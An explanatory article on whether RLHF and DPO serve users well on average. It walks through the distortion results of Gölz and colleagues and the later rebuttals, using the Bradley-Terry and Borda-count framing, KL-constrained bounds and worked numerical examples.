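# Do RLHF and DPO serve the average user? The dispute over distortion, and whether the algorithms or the preference data cause it

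## Training on human comparisons, and what distortion measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that people find useful. People compare pairs of responses, and a training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of response they picked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular, simpler method with the same goal. Both methods treat the comparisons as if one person had made them, although they come from many people who disagree.

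Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether a model trained this way serves its users well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that RLHF and DPO can leave users with a small fraction of the achievable average utility, and that the loss can grow exponentially as people's choices become more reliable. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attributed the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people judged and the responses that the model tended to give before training, rather than to a basic property of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues had already identified this mismatch and left open the case where the two match, which the 2026 paper takes up. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

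### From comparisons to a trained model

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this distribution a policy. The reference policy, written π_ref, is the model before preference training, typically a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

RLHF begins with responses for people to judge. The developer draws them from the data distribution, μ, which need not equal π_ref. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. If a developer used many such judgments to train a third model, μ would describe the writing of Claude and GPT-4o, and π_ref would describe the writing of the third model.

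People then pick the better response from each pair. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out rules for it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). But each comparison records only which response won, not whether the judge thought the other was nearly as good or worthless.

From the pooled comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It puts the probability that x beats y at

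σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable:

r = the function that maximises Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over all comparisons.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from π_ref. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

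KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π_ref(x)),

with natural logarithms and the sum running over responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. RLHF picks the policy π with the highest expected reward among all those whose divergence stays within a KL budget τ. Together these permitted policies make up the KL ball around π_ref.

Raising a response to a given probability uses more of the budget if the reference policy rarely gives that response. If the other responses shrink in proportion, going from 25% to 50% uses about 0.14, while going from one in a million to 50% uses about 6.2. Training can therefore shift probability among responses that the reference policy already gives often, but it can hardly introduce those it almost never gives, however high their reward.

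In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty from the expected reward rather than set a hard budget. The penalty is λ times the divergence, where λ is the KL coefficient. Multiplying each π_ref(x) by e^(r(x)/λ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 then gives the best policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under a budget equal to its divergence from π_ref.

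DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the idealised setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, it produces the same policy as RLHF, so the losses they find for RLHF also apply to DPO.

A third method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), selects a policy that no other policy in the KL ball beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. It does not assign each response a single score.

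### How users choose, and what β means

To find out how a whole population fares, one needs a model of the people in it. Gölz and colleagues give every user a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each response x, and let utilities differ from user to user in any way at all. A user asked to compare x with y prefers x with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to each user separately, with the user's own utilities in place of the fitted reward. The parameter β is the same for all users and sets how reliably their choices follow utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives an equivalent description in which a user perceives each utility with a random error, of typical size proportional to 1/β, and picks whichever option looks better.

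In the extreme case, where one response is worth 1 to a user and the other 0, β is the natural logarithm of the odds that the user picks the better one. If the user picks the worthless response 1% of the time, those odds are 99 to 1 and β is about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues offer this figure as a plausible order of magnitude but did not measure it.

| Chance of picking the worst response over the best | β | Chance of picking the better response when it is better by only 0.2 |
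|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 61% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 80% |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 94% |

The table also helps show how much faster an exponential loss grows than a linear one. The odds of choosing the best response over the worst are e^β, so when errors fall from 1% to 0.1%, a loss proportional to β rises by half, while a loss proportional to e^β rises tenfold.

This model relies heavily on the assumption that the strength of a preference matches how consistently a person chooses by it. Under this assumption, a careless judge with strong views looks the same as a careful judge with weak ones, and a person who always prefers British spelling but hardly cares about it looks like someone with much at stake. The results on both sides of the dispute rest on a model of this kind.

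In the distortion results, β is always the Bradley-Terry parameter, but the letter has other meanings elsewhere. Papers on DPO normally use it for the KL penalty weight, λ above; in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), for example, rewards are divided by β. Halpern and colleagues write η for the Bradley-Terry parameter and use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

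### The user whom the reward model describes

Reward fitting pools everyone's choices. With enough data, the share of comparisons x wins against y approaches the population average of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), and RLHF fits one set of scores to all these shares at once.

If half the users get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from response y, and the other half get the reverse, each response wins half the comparisons and the fitted scores are equal. Equal scores describe a user who is indifferent between the two responses, but nobody in this population is indifferent. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population split between strong opposing preferences from one in which everybody is indifferent.

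With three responses, the scores can fail to reproduce even the shares. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and each group's first, second and third choices have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Majorities then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because a would need a higher score than b, b than c, and c than a. If the judges see all pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same score, so the fitted user is again indifferent while every real user has a clear favourite.

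Gölz and colleagues call the person behind the fitted reward a "mythical user", the single user whose tastes would best explain the data. Fitting one user to many people's judgments means trading some people's preferences against others'. Which pairs the model fits well depends on which pairs the judges saw most often, so it depends on μ. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe reward fitting as a way of aggregating preferences, and show that in an idealised case it ranks responses exactly as an eighteenth-century voting rule would.

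### Average utility and distortion

What the mythical user likes matters only through what it does to real users. The average utility of a response is its mean utility over the population, and the average utility of a policy is the mean over the responses it gives:

AvgUtil(x) = E[u(x)], over users drawn from the population,

AvgUtil(π) = E[AvgUtil(x)], over responses x drawn from π.

Distortion compares the average utility that a method delivers with the best that anyone could have delivered under the same limit:

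distortion = the worst case of [ max AvgUtil(π) over all π in the KL ball ] / AvgUtil(π_method).

A distortion of 1 means users get the best average utility available, while 5 means that in the worst case they get a fifth of it. The worst case ranges over populations, reference policies and KL budgets. Gölz and colleagues take the number of comparisons to infinity, so the ratio excludes any loss from a small sample. They also study one prompt at a time, which sets aside the problem of generalising from prompts with comparisons to prompts without them.

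The numerator is based on a hypothetical policy whose designer knows every user's utilities but must obey the same KL budget. Without that limit, RLHF would be penalized for failing to produce responses that the budget rules out. The budget also has to be fixed in advance. Gölz and colleagues considered setting the benchmark's budget to match how far each method moved from the reference policy, but rejected the idea because a method that never changed the reference policy would then be compared only with itself and score a perfect 1.

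Distortion is a worst-case measure, so a large value shows only that some possible population would fare badly. RLHF could have exponential distortion and still serve nearly all of its actual users well. An upper bound on distortion is more informative about actual users because it holds for every population that fits the theoretical model.

Users can be poorly served even when distortion is 1, its best possible value. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each getting a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of one half, and therefore a distortion of 1. A system that could tell the types apart and give each its favourite would reach an average of 1. The benchmark in the dispute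 over RLHF is the best single policy for everyone, so distortion does not measure what users lose from the lack of personalisation.

Average utility is one possible standard among several. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would think the first response fairer. Gölz and colleagues claim only that high average utility is necessary for success with a varied population. It is still a useful test, because a method that can fail it badly has a problem on almost any view of fairness.

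### What votes leave out, and what noise puts back

Distortion comes from voting theory. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 to measure how much welfare an election can lose because voters rank the candidates without reporting how much they value each one.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the loss comes from. Suppose users ask for a cake recipe. Response x is long and replaces the nuts, while response y is short and includes them. For the 30% of users who are allergic to nuts, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. For the other 70%, who want something quick, x is worth 0 and y is worth 0.2. The average utility of x is 0.30 and that of y is 0.14.

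Suppose first that everyone always picks the response with the higher utility. Then y wins 70% of the comparisons. A method that follows the majority gives everyone y, and users get less than half the utility they could have had, a ratio of 0.30 / 0.14, or about 2.1. If y were worth only 0.01 to the majority, every vote would stay the same, but the ratio would rise to about 43. It grows without limit as the value of y to the majority approaches zero.

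Classical work on distortion rules out this way of making distortion infinite by normalising utilities, typically so that each voter's add up to 1. Even then, with m candidates, the best that any deterministic rule can guarantee is a distortion of order m², as Alipour and Goyal recount. Plurality achieves this bound, although it counts only first choices and is notorious for letting spoiler candidates decide elections. Borda and Copeland, which theorists regard much more highly, have no finite bound. Even rules that pick the winner partly by chance have a distortion that grows at least with the square root of m. Because a language model's possible responses are practically unlimited, a guarantee that weakens as m grows is useless for it.

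When people sometimes choose against their own preference, they do so more often the less they care, so vote shares depend on how strong their preferences are. In the recipe example with β at 4.6, the allergic users pick x 99% of the time. Users for whom y is better by 0.2 pick y only 71% of the time, so x wins 49.7% of all comparisons, up from 30% when everyone always chose the response they preferred. If y is better by just 0.01, the majority's choices are close to coin flips and x wins 64%. The two cases used to produce identical votes, but now they differ, and the response with the higher average utility wins when the majority hardly cares.

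In the original case, x still loses narrowly, so RLHF with no binding KL budget would give everyone y, for an average utility of 0.14 against a possible 0.30. Now suppose π_ref gives each response half the time, for an average utility of 0.22, and the KL budget is about 0.19, which allows a policy to give either response at most 80% of the time. The best permitted policy favours x and reaches 0.268, while RLHF favours y and reaches 0.172. The budget reduces the ratio of the best possible average to RLHF's average from about 2.1 to about 1.6, but RLHF still leaves users worse off on average than π_ref did.

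Votes reveal only part of the intensity of people's preferences because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Gölz and colleagues drew inspiration from earlier work by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which the relationship is a straight line. If each person voted for an option with a probability equal to its utility, the vote totals would, over many voters, be proportional to total utility, and the best option would win. Under the logistic curve, a strong preference moves the vote less than proportionally. At a β of 4.6, a utility gap of 0.2 raises the chance of a correct choice 21 percentage points above one half. A gap of 1 is five times as large but raises it by only 49 points, little more than twice as much, so the allergic users count for less than half as much as their stake warrants.

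Raising β makes this worse, even though it makes each person's choices more reliable. In the limit, as Brodkey and colleagues remark, choices follow the order of utilities perfectly and reveal nothing about intensity, as in the classical setting. Asking the same person to make the same comparison many times would solve the problem, because the frequency of each answer would show the size of the gap in utility. But preference data seldom include such repeats. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, a user may supply only one comparison, and the pooled data don't show which users are alike.

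## RLHF as a voting rule, and the loss no method can avoid

Without a KL limit, training can put all of a policy's probability on the response with the highest reward. Developers do not train models this way, but in this case the reference policy no longer restricts the choice, so any utility that users lose must come from the comparisons and from how the method turns them into a ranking. Gölz and colleagues treat this case as a test of whether training pushes a policy in a useful direction at all.

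### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

The eighteenth-century voting rule that reward fitting reproduces is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against responses drawn from the data distribution μ:

Borda(x) = Σ μ(y) p(x ≻ y), summed over responses y.

Here p(x ≻ y) is the win rate of x against y over the whole population, and a comparison of x with itself counts as half a win.

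Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the link. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both responses in each pair independently from μ, and may give every response any score. Maximum likelihood then chooses the scores r that maximise

Σ μ(x) μ(y) p(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all pairs.

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score must be zero. For the score r(x), this condition works out to

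Σ μ(y) p(x ≻ y) = Σ μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the Borda score of x. The right side is the share of comparisons x would win if the mythical user made all of them. So the mythical user and the real population agree on how often each response wins overall, even where they disagree about particular pairs.

With the fitted scores fixed, the function f(t) = Σ μ(y) σ(t − r(y)) rises with t. By the equation above, Borda(x) = f(r(x)) for every response x, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. With no KL limit, RLHF therefore gives everyone the Borda winner.

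Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry later arrived at it independently, as did Lester Ford. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result about rankings in nearly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in 2023.

The Borda count favours responses that do fairly well against many alternatives over responses that some people love and others reject. Supporters like this because the winner tends to be a compromise, while critics say it rewards blandness.

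Borda scores also depend on which responses the judges saw. In the earlier example, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With β at 4.6, each of these majorities is 61%. If b appears twice as often as a or c, the scores change from a three-way tie to 52.7% for a, 50% for b and 47.3% for c, and RLHF gives everyone a. This happens without any change in preferences, because a is compared more often with b, which most people like less than a. A developer could cause this by accident, by sampling many paraphrases of b.

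Real reward models only approximate the Borda count. One neural network scores all prompts and responses, so the developer cannot adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank y above x even when every annotator prefers x. The results below do not account for this kind of error.

### How closely votes follow average utility

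RLHF picks the response with the most wins, whereas distortion depends on average utility. To relate the two, Gölz and colleagues prove that a win rate always lies between two linear functions of the average utilities. Write L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Then for any population and any two responses,

β(ℓ·AvgUtil(x) − L·AvgUtil(y)) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·AvgUtil(x) − ℓ·AvgUtil(y)).

L is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, where it is steepest. The number ℓ is the slope of the straight line from the centre of the curve to its point at β, which corresponds to the strongest preference a user can have. When β is 5, L is 0.25 and ℓ is about 0.099.

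The upper bound starts from a single user. If the user prefers x, the relevant half of the curve bends downwards and lies below its tangent at the centre, which has slope L. If the user prefers y, the relevant half bends upwards and lies below the straight line of slope ℓ. In both cases the user's chance of picking x exceeds one half by at most β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)). This bound is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over users replaces each utility with its average. Swapping x and y gives the lower bound.

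The lemma limits how badly a majority can go wrong between two responses. If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the upper bound cannot be negative, and so

AvgUtil(y) / AvgUtil(x) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β of 4 or more, this ratio is within 4% of β/2. At a β of 4.6 it is about 2.34. The earlier recipe example, which used the same β, is close to the worst case for two responses. The short recipe narrowly won although the long one's average utility was 2.1 times as high.

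### A loss that one comparison per user makes unavoidable

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method of turning the comparisons into a policy can guarantee a distortion below the same ratio, L/ℓ, once the number of possible responses is large. This holds even with unlimited data.

The proof describes a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. One response, a, is special. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from a and 0 from everything else. The majority gets 0 from a and a small utility ε from each of the other responses. The size of the minority is chosen to satisfy

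minority share × (σ(β) − 1/2) = majority share × (σ(βε) − 1/2),

which makes a win exactly half its comparisons. The other responses are equally good for every user, so they also win half their comparisons with one another.

With β at 5 and ε at 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of users. Minority users pick *a* 99.3% of the time and majority users pick it 48.8% of the time, so users overall pick it about half the time. The average utility of *a* is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 of every other response.

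The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens. Per unit of utility at stake, a majority member moves the chance of a vote for *a* by 1.25 and a minority member by 0.493. The ratio is L/ℓ = 2.53.

Whichever pair the developer asks about, each response is equally likely to be preferred, so the data would look the same if a different response were the special one. Any method must give at least one of the m responses a probability of 1/m or less, and in the worst case that response is a. At a β of 5, the worst-case ratio is therefore at least about 2.2 with ten responses and 2.5 with a hundred. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or knowing β does not lower it.

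The floor does not depend on the utilities being as tiny as they are in this example. Alipour and Goyal identify a related weakness in the whole framework. People choose by differences in utility, but distortion is a ratio, so a response can look terrible by the ratio and still win many votes. But with β still at 5, ε set to 0.35 and the minority enlarged to 42%, every comparison is again a fair coin toss, while a has an average utility of 0.42 and every other response has 0.20. The ratio is slightly lower, at 2.04, but the difference is more than a fifth of the whole utility scale.

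### How far RLHF is from the floor

NLHF, the method based on head-to-head contests between policies, limits the loss to exactly the minimum that no method can avoid, but RLHF does not. Gölz and colleagues show RLHF's shortfall using an example with three responses, one of which, b, appears in nearly all comparisons in the data.

At a β of 5, the construction can produce average utilities of about 0.034 for a, 0.025 for b and 0.010 for c. Response a ties with b, and c narrowly beats b. Since almost every comparison is against b, c has the highest Borda score and RLHF gives it to everyone. Response a would beat c in a direct comparison, with 50.9% of the vote, but such comparisons are too rare to change the result.

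The losses in this example multiply. Response b ties with c although it is 2.53 times as good, and a ties with b although it is 1.37 times as good, so a is 3.48 times as good as the winner. As β grows, the second factor (1.37 here) approaches 2. The distortion of RLHF is therefore at least (1 − o(1))β, a lower bound whose ratio to β approaches 1.

In 2025 the best known upper bound was much higher. Gölz and colleagues used the lemma once to limit how much better the average response in μ could be than the Borda winner, and again to limit how much better the best response could be. Each use multiplied the bound by L/ℓ, giving (L/ℓ)², which grows like β². The true worst case for RLHF could have been anywhere between β and a multiple of β².

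Alipour and Goyal closed most of this gap in 2026 by proving that Borda's distortion is at most

β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is exactly twice the floor. Their argument measures the winner and the best response from a common baseline: the share of comparisons that a response worthless to everybody would win. Let w be the Borda winner, let x* be the response with the highest average utility, and let AvgUtil(μ) be the average utility of a response drawn from μ.

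1. Because the logistic curve is never steeper than at its centre, the score of w exceeds the baseline by at most βL·AvgUtil(w).
2. The score of x* exceeds the same baseline by at least βℓ·(AvgUtil(x*) − AvgUtil(μ)). Since w has the higher score, L·AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ·(AvgUtil(x*) − AvgUtil(μ)).
3. Borda scores average one half, so w scores at least one half. The baseline falls short of one half by at least βℓ·AvgUtil(μ). Hence L·AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ·AvgUtil(μ).

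Adding the inequalities in steps 2 and 3 removes AvgUtil(μ) and leaves 2L·AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ·AvgUtil(x*), which is the bound.

The table gives results for several values of β. The first column of results applies to every method that receives one comparison per user, and the other columns apply to RLHF without a KL limit.

| β | Floor for any method | RLHF's worst case is at least | 2025 ceiling for RLHF | 2026 ceiling for RLHF |
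|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 | 2.75 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

At a β of 5, RLHF always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average utility, and no method can guarantee more than about two fifths. Below a β of about 3.8, where judges are very noisy, the 2025 ceiling is lower than the newer one and so remains the stronger result. A β of 10 is rather extreme, since it describes users who would pick a worthless response over a perfect one about once in 22,000 comparisons.

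Alipour and Goyal note that the newer bound holds for any μ. Without a KL limit, a bad choice of μ can raise the loss to at most twice the floor, provided that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. The exponential loss that Gölz and colleagues found requires both a bad choice of μ and a KL limit.

The bounds for RLHF require the two members of each pair to be sampled independently. They also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous language models, because it ranks the models by the same Bradley-Terry fit. But the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that when the two members of a pair are not independent, the top-ranked model can be worse than another by an arbitrarily large factor.

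### Other ways of counting the same preferences

Some familiar voting rules do far worse than a distortion that grows only in proportion to β. Under plurality, for example, users name only their favourite response, and the one named most often wins. Suppose they choose from a hundred responses. For 2% of users, one response is worth 1 and the rest nothing. For the other 98%, that response is worth nothing and each of the remaining 99 is worth 1. At a β of 5, the minority's response gets 1.2% of the votes and each of the others gets 1.0%, because the majority splits its votes. Plurality therefore selects a response with an average utility of 0.02 when 0.98 was available. In pairwise comparisons, the same users would reject that response 97% of the time.

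Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion is at least about half the smaller of e^β and the number of responses. Distortion can therefore grow exponentially in β, even without a KL limit, if the feedback records only first choices. Pairwise comparisons avoid this because near-identical responses do not take wins from one another.

Developers often ask several annotators about the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer. This discards the size of each majority and, according to Halpern and colleagues, turns reward fitting from the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Losing this information makes little difference to the worst-case distortion. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland as for Borda, and a lower bound that also approaches β.

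They also show that a deterministic rule cannot reach the floor for large β if it uses only win rates rounded to a fixed precision. Its distortion is at least about (5/8)β, while the floor is β/2. This limit does not apply to NLHF because it can spread probability over several responses.

### What a second comparison could reveal

The proof of the floor depends on each user answering only once. If each user in the earlier population, with β at 5 and ε at 0.01, compared a with two different alternatives, minority members would pick a almost every time, so a user who picked a once would be slightly more likely to pick it again. If users answer each question independently, their two answers about a agree 51.2% of the time, compared with 50% for any other response. With enough users, a method that used this pattern could identify a, even though every win rate is still one half.

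RLHF cannot use the pattern, because reward fitting adds up wins and ignores who gave which answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the floor to a wide class of methods that in effect share this limitation. They raise the majority's utility slightly, so that response a narrowly loses to every other response. Voting theorists call such a response a Condorcet loser, and most well-regarded voting rules avoid electing one. The floor still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, however many comparisons each user supplies. Both RLHF and NLHF belong to this class.

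A method that beat the floor would therefore sometimes have to choose a response that loses every majority contest, because its supporters care more. That choice may be right on utilitarian grounds, but it would be hard to defend to the majority. No one knows how well such methods could do. In Alipour and Goyal's model, every voter submits a full ranking, which contains many comparisons. They list the best achievable distortion for deterministic rules as an open problem.

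Changing what people are asked looks more promising than changing how their answers are combined. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population, if utilities depend on known features of the responses in a simple way. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can do much the same under similar assumptions, and the time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Whatever causes RLHF's exponential loss, the part below the floor comes from asking each person for only one comparison, which records which response they prefer but not by how much, so neither a different training algorithm nor a better match between μ and the reference policy can remove it.

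## The case against the algorithm: RLHF's exponential lower bound

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion cannot grow exponentially with β. But developers always use some limit, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this limit can make the distortion far larger. For problems with at least three responses, they construct a sequence of cases in which RLHF's distortion is e^Ω(β), meaning it grows at least as fast as e^(kβ) for some fixed k above zero. The bound also applies to DPO.

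The KL limit matters because without it only the top of the reward model's ranking affects the policy, so errors lower down do no harm. The limit may prevent the policy from choosing the highest-scoring response, and the policy then depends on how the reward model ranks the others. In the proof, the reward model ranks the worse ones above the better ones.

### Three jokes

Suppose users ask for a joke and the judges see three. Joke c comes from a stronger model, and most people find it very funny. Joke a is a weak pun that the same people find slightly amusing. Joke b is about medieval Latin grammar. The few people who get it love it and don't find the other two funny. The example's structure comes from Gölz and colleagues, but the jokes and the worked figures are illustrative.

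With β at 5, let the users be as follows.

| | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Joke c is the best choice for the population. If c is unavailable, a is the better choice because it is about 6.5 times as good as b. Users also prefer a to b in 71% of direct comparisons.

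Jokes a and b both nearly always lose to c. But b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 3.2%, so b looks slightly better than a to anyone who sees only these results.

This happens because the majority's preference for a over b barely affects how often its members pick either one over c. A majority member picks a over c 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. A minority member picks b over c 99.3% of the time but a over c only half the time, because a and c are equally worthless to them, a difference of 49 points. The majority is about 32 times as large as the minority, but each minority member shifts the result about 44 times as much as each majority member.

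The flattening of the logistic curve makes an intense minority count for too much here, whereas in the example behind the floor it made one count for too little. When the majority compare a with b directly, their mild preference for a moves their choices 23 points away from one half. When they compare each joke with c instead, their choices lie at the flat end of the curve, where the same preference barely changes them.

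### One set of scores cannot fit all three win rates

The reward model would rank a above b if the judges compared the two often enough. But if c appears 200 times as often as a or b in the data, only one in 401 comparisons between two different jokes sets a against b. The Borda score of b is then 3.98% and that of a is 3.81%, so the reward model ranks b above a. When c appears less than about 109 times as often as either of the others, the direct comparisons have enough weight to keep a ahead.

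The reward model has to fit all these choices with one score per joke. Reproducing the 71% win rate of a over b requires a's score to be 0.89 higher than b's, but reproducing the two win rates against c requires a's score to be 0.12 lower than b's. No set of scores can do both. Maximum likelihood gives the most weight to the pairs that appear most often, and it puts a about 0.05 below b.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons between different jokes | Win rate among real users | Win rate for the mythical user |
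|---|---|---|---|
| b against c | 49.9% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| a against c | 49.9% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| a against b | 0.2% | 70.9% | 48.8% |

The fit is excellent for the two common pairs and badly wrong for the rare one. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the developer already has unlimited comparisons of every pair, including a against b, and the error depends on the proportions in which the pairs appear. Gölz and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the reward-based approach itself.

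This is also their best reason for blaming the algorithm. The comparisons clearly show whether users prefer a or b, which is what matters here, but reward fitting overrides that result with indirect evidence from c. NLHF uses the win rate of each pair separately, and its loss on the same data does not exceed the floor.

### How the KL limit makes the error costly

Without a KL limit, the error would be harmless because RLHF would give everyone c, which has by far the highest reward and also the highest average utility.

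The proof therefore uses a reference policy that produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. In the example, the model being trained can tell the pun or the Latin joke but would hardly ever come up with the stronger model's joke. If the KL budget is 1, the policy can settle on either a or b, because moving from an even split to always giving the same joke uses about 0.69.

In the extreme case, π_ref never gives c, so no permitted policy can give it either. The best permitted policy always tells the pun and achieves an average utility of 0.194. RLHF always tells the Latin joke, because that joke's reward is slightly higher, and achieves 0.030. Before training, the model split evenly between the two jokes and achieved 0.112. Preference training therefore reduces average utility by nearly a factor of four, even though every judge reported their preferences in the ordinary way.

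A tiny difference in reward is enough for this. RLHF maximises reward as far as the budget permits, so with only a and b to choose from, a lead of 0.05 has the same effect as a lead of 5.

Gölz and colleagues let π_ref give c with a small probability ε instead of zero. They show that with a budget of 1, no permitted policy can give c with a probability above 2 / log(1/ε). This limit approaches zero as ε shrinks, but very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of ε, so the example needs an extremely small ε to produce its full effect. Solving for the two policies at several values of ε gives the following results.

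| Probability of c under π_ref | Average utility under RLHF | Best average utility permitted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.187 | 0.229 | 1.2 |
| 10^(−30) | 0.088 | 0.198 | 2.2 |
| 10^(−130) | 0.033 | 0.195 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.194 | 6.5 |

Even when c starts with a one-in-a-million chance, RLHF uses most of its budget to raise that chance to about 9%, because c's reward is 3.3 higher than the other jokes' rewards, while b's is only 0.05 higher than a's. The rest of the policy stays close to an even split, and users end up better off than before training. RLHF concentrates on b only when c is so unlikely that trying to raise its chance is almost useless.

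A language model can easily assign a probability of 10^(−130) to one particular text of a few hundred words. But c in the example stands for everything that the majority would enjoy as much as the best joke, so π_ref would have to be almost incapable of producing any of it. The proof is valid for any ε above zero because a lower bound on distortion needs only one bad case for each β. For the example to occur in practice, though, the mismatch would have to be far greater than a difference in style between two models.

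### Why the loss grows exponentially

With a larger β, the majority almost never picks a or b over c, so even a very small minority can put b ahead of a. The average utility of b equals the minority's share of users, so it falls as the minority shrinks, while the average utility of a falls much more slowly.

Suppose β is 10, the minority is 0.02% of users, and a is worth 0.1 to the majority. If c appears 30,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model again scores b higher.

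| | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of users | 3% | 0.02% |
| Win rate of b against c | 3.63% | 0.0245% |
| Win rate of a against c | 3.24% | 0.0223% |
| Win rate of a against b | 71% | 73% |
| How many times as often as a or b c must appear for b to outrank a | 109 | about 21,000 |
| Average utility of a | 0.194 | 0.100 |
| Average utility of b | 0.030 | 0.0002 |
| Ratio of a to b | 6.5 | about 500 |

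Doubling β multiplies the ratio by nearly 80 and the data imbalance that the example needs by almost 200. The exponential loss therefore comes from data that become exponentially more lopsided as β rises, together with a reference policy that avoids the response that dominates those data.

The general proof has the same structure. Gölz and colleagues make a worth 1/β to the majority and set the minority's share of users to δ = 10 / (10 + e^β). They then compare how b and a do against c:

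1. The minority's choices raise the win rate of b above that of a by at least δ/3, provided that β is at least 2.
2. The majority's choices lower it by at most (e/10)·δ, which is about 0.27δ.
3. The result is a lead for b of at least 0.06δ. If c dominates the data sufficiently, this lead outweighs the direct comparisons in which a beats b.

The average utility of a is (1 − δ)/β and that of b is δ. Their ratio is exactly e^β / (10β), which is about 3 when β is 5 and 220 when β is 10. The worked example has higher ratios because its minorities are smaller than those in the proof. The proof leaves a wide margin to keep the algebra simple.

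The proof replaces c with at least 4e^β separate responses that every user values equally, about 600 of them when β is 5. Judges then see each response equally often, so the result doesn't depend on a developer showing them the same one thousands of times, which could seem unrealistic. In the joke example, a developer could collect hundreds of different jokes from the stronger model, all similarly funny, and only one pun and one Latin joke.

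The size of β determines whether the exponential result matters in practice. If a is worth 1/β to the majority, the example's ratio can approach the values in the last column as c comes to dominate the data and its probability under π_ref goes to zero. The middle column repeats the loss that RLHF can cause without a KL limit.

| β | RLHF's worst case without a KL limit is at least | The three-joke example approaches |
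|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.55 | 1.4 |
| 4.6 | 3.15 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 641 |

If judges pick a worthless response over a perfect one 10% of the time, the example adds nothing to the earlier results. At an error rate of 1%, which Gölz and colleagues consider plausible, it roughly doubles the known loss. The loss reaches the hundreds only when judges are much more reliable than that.

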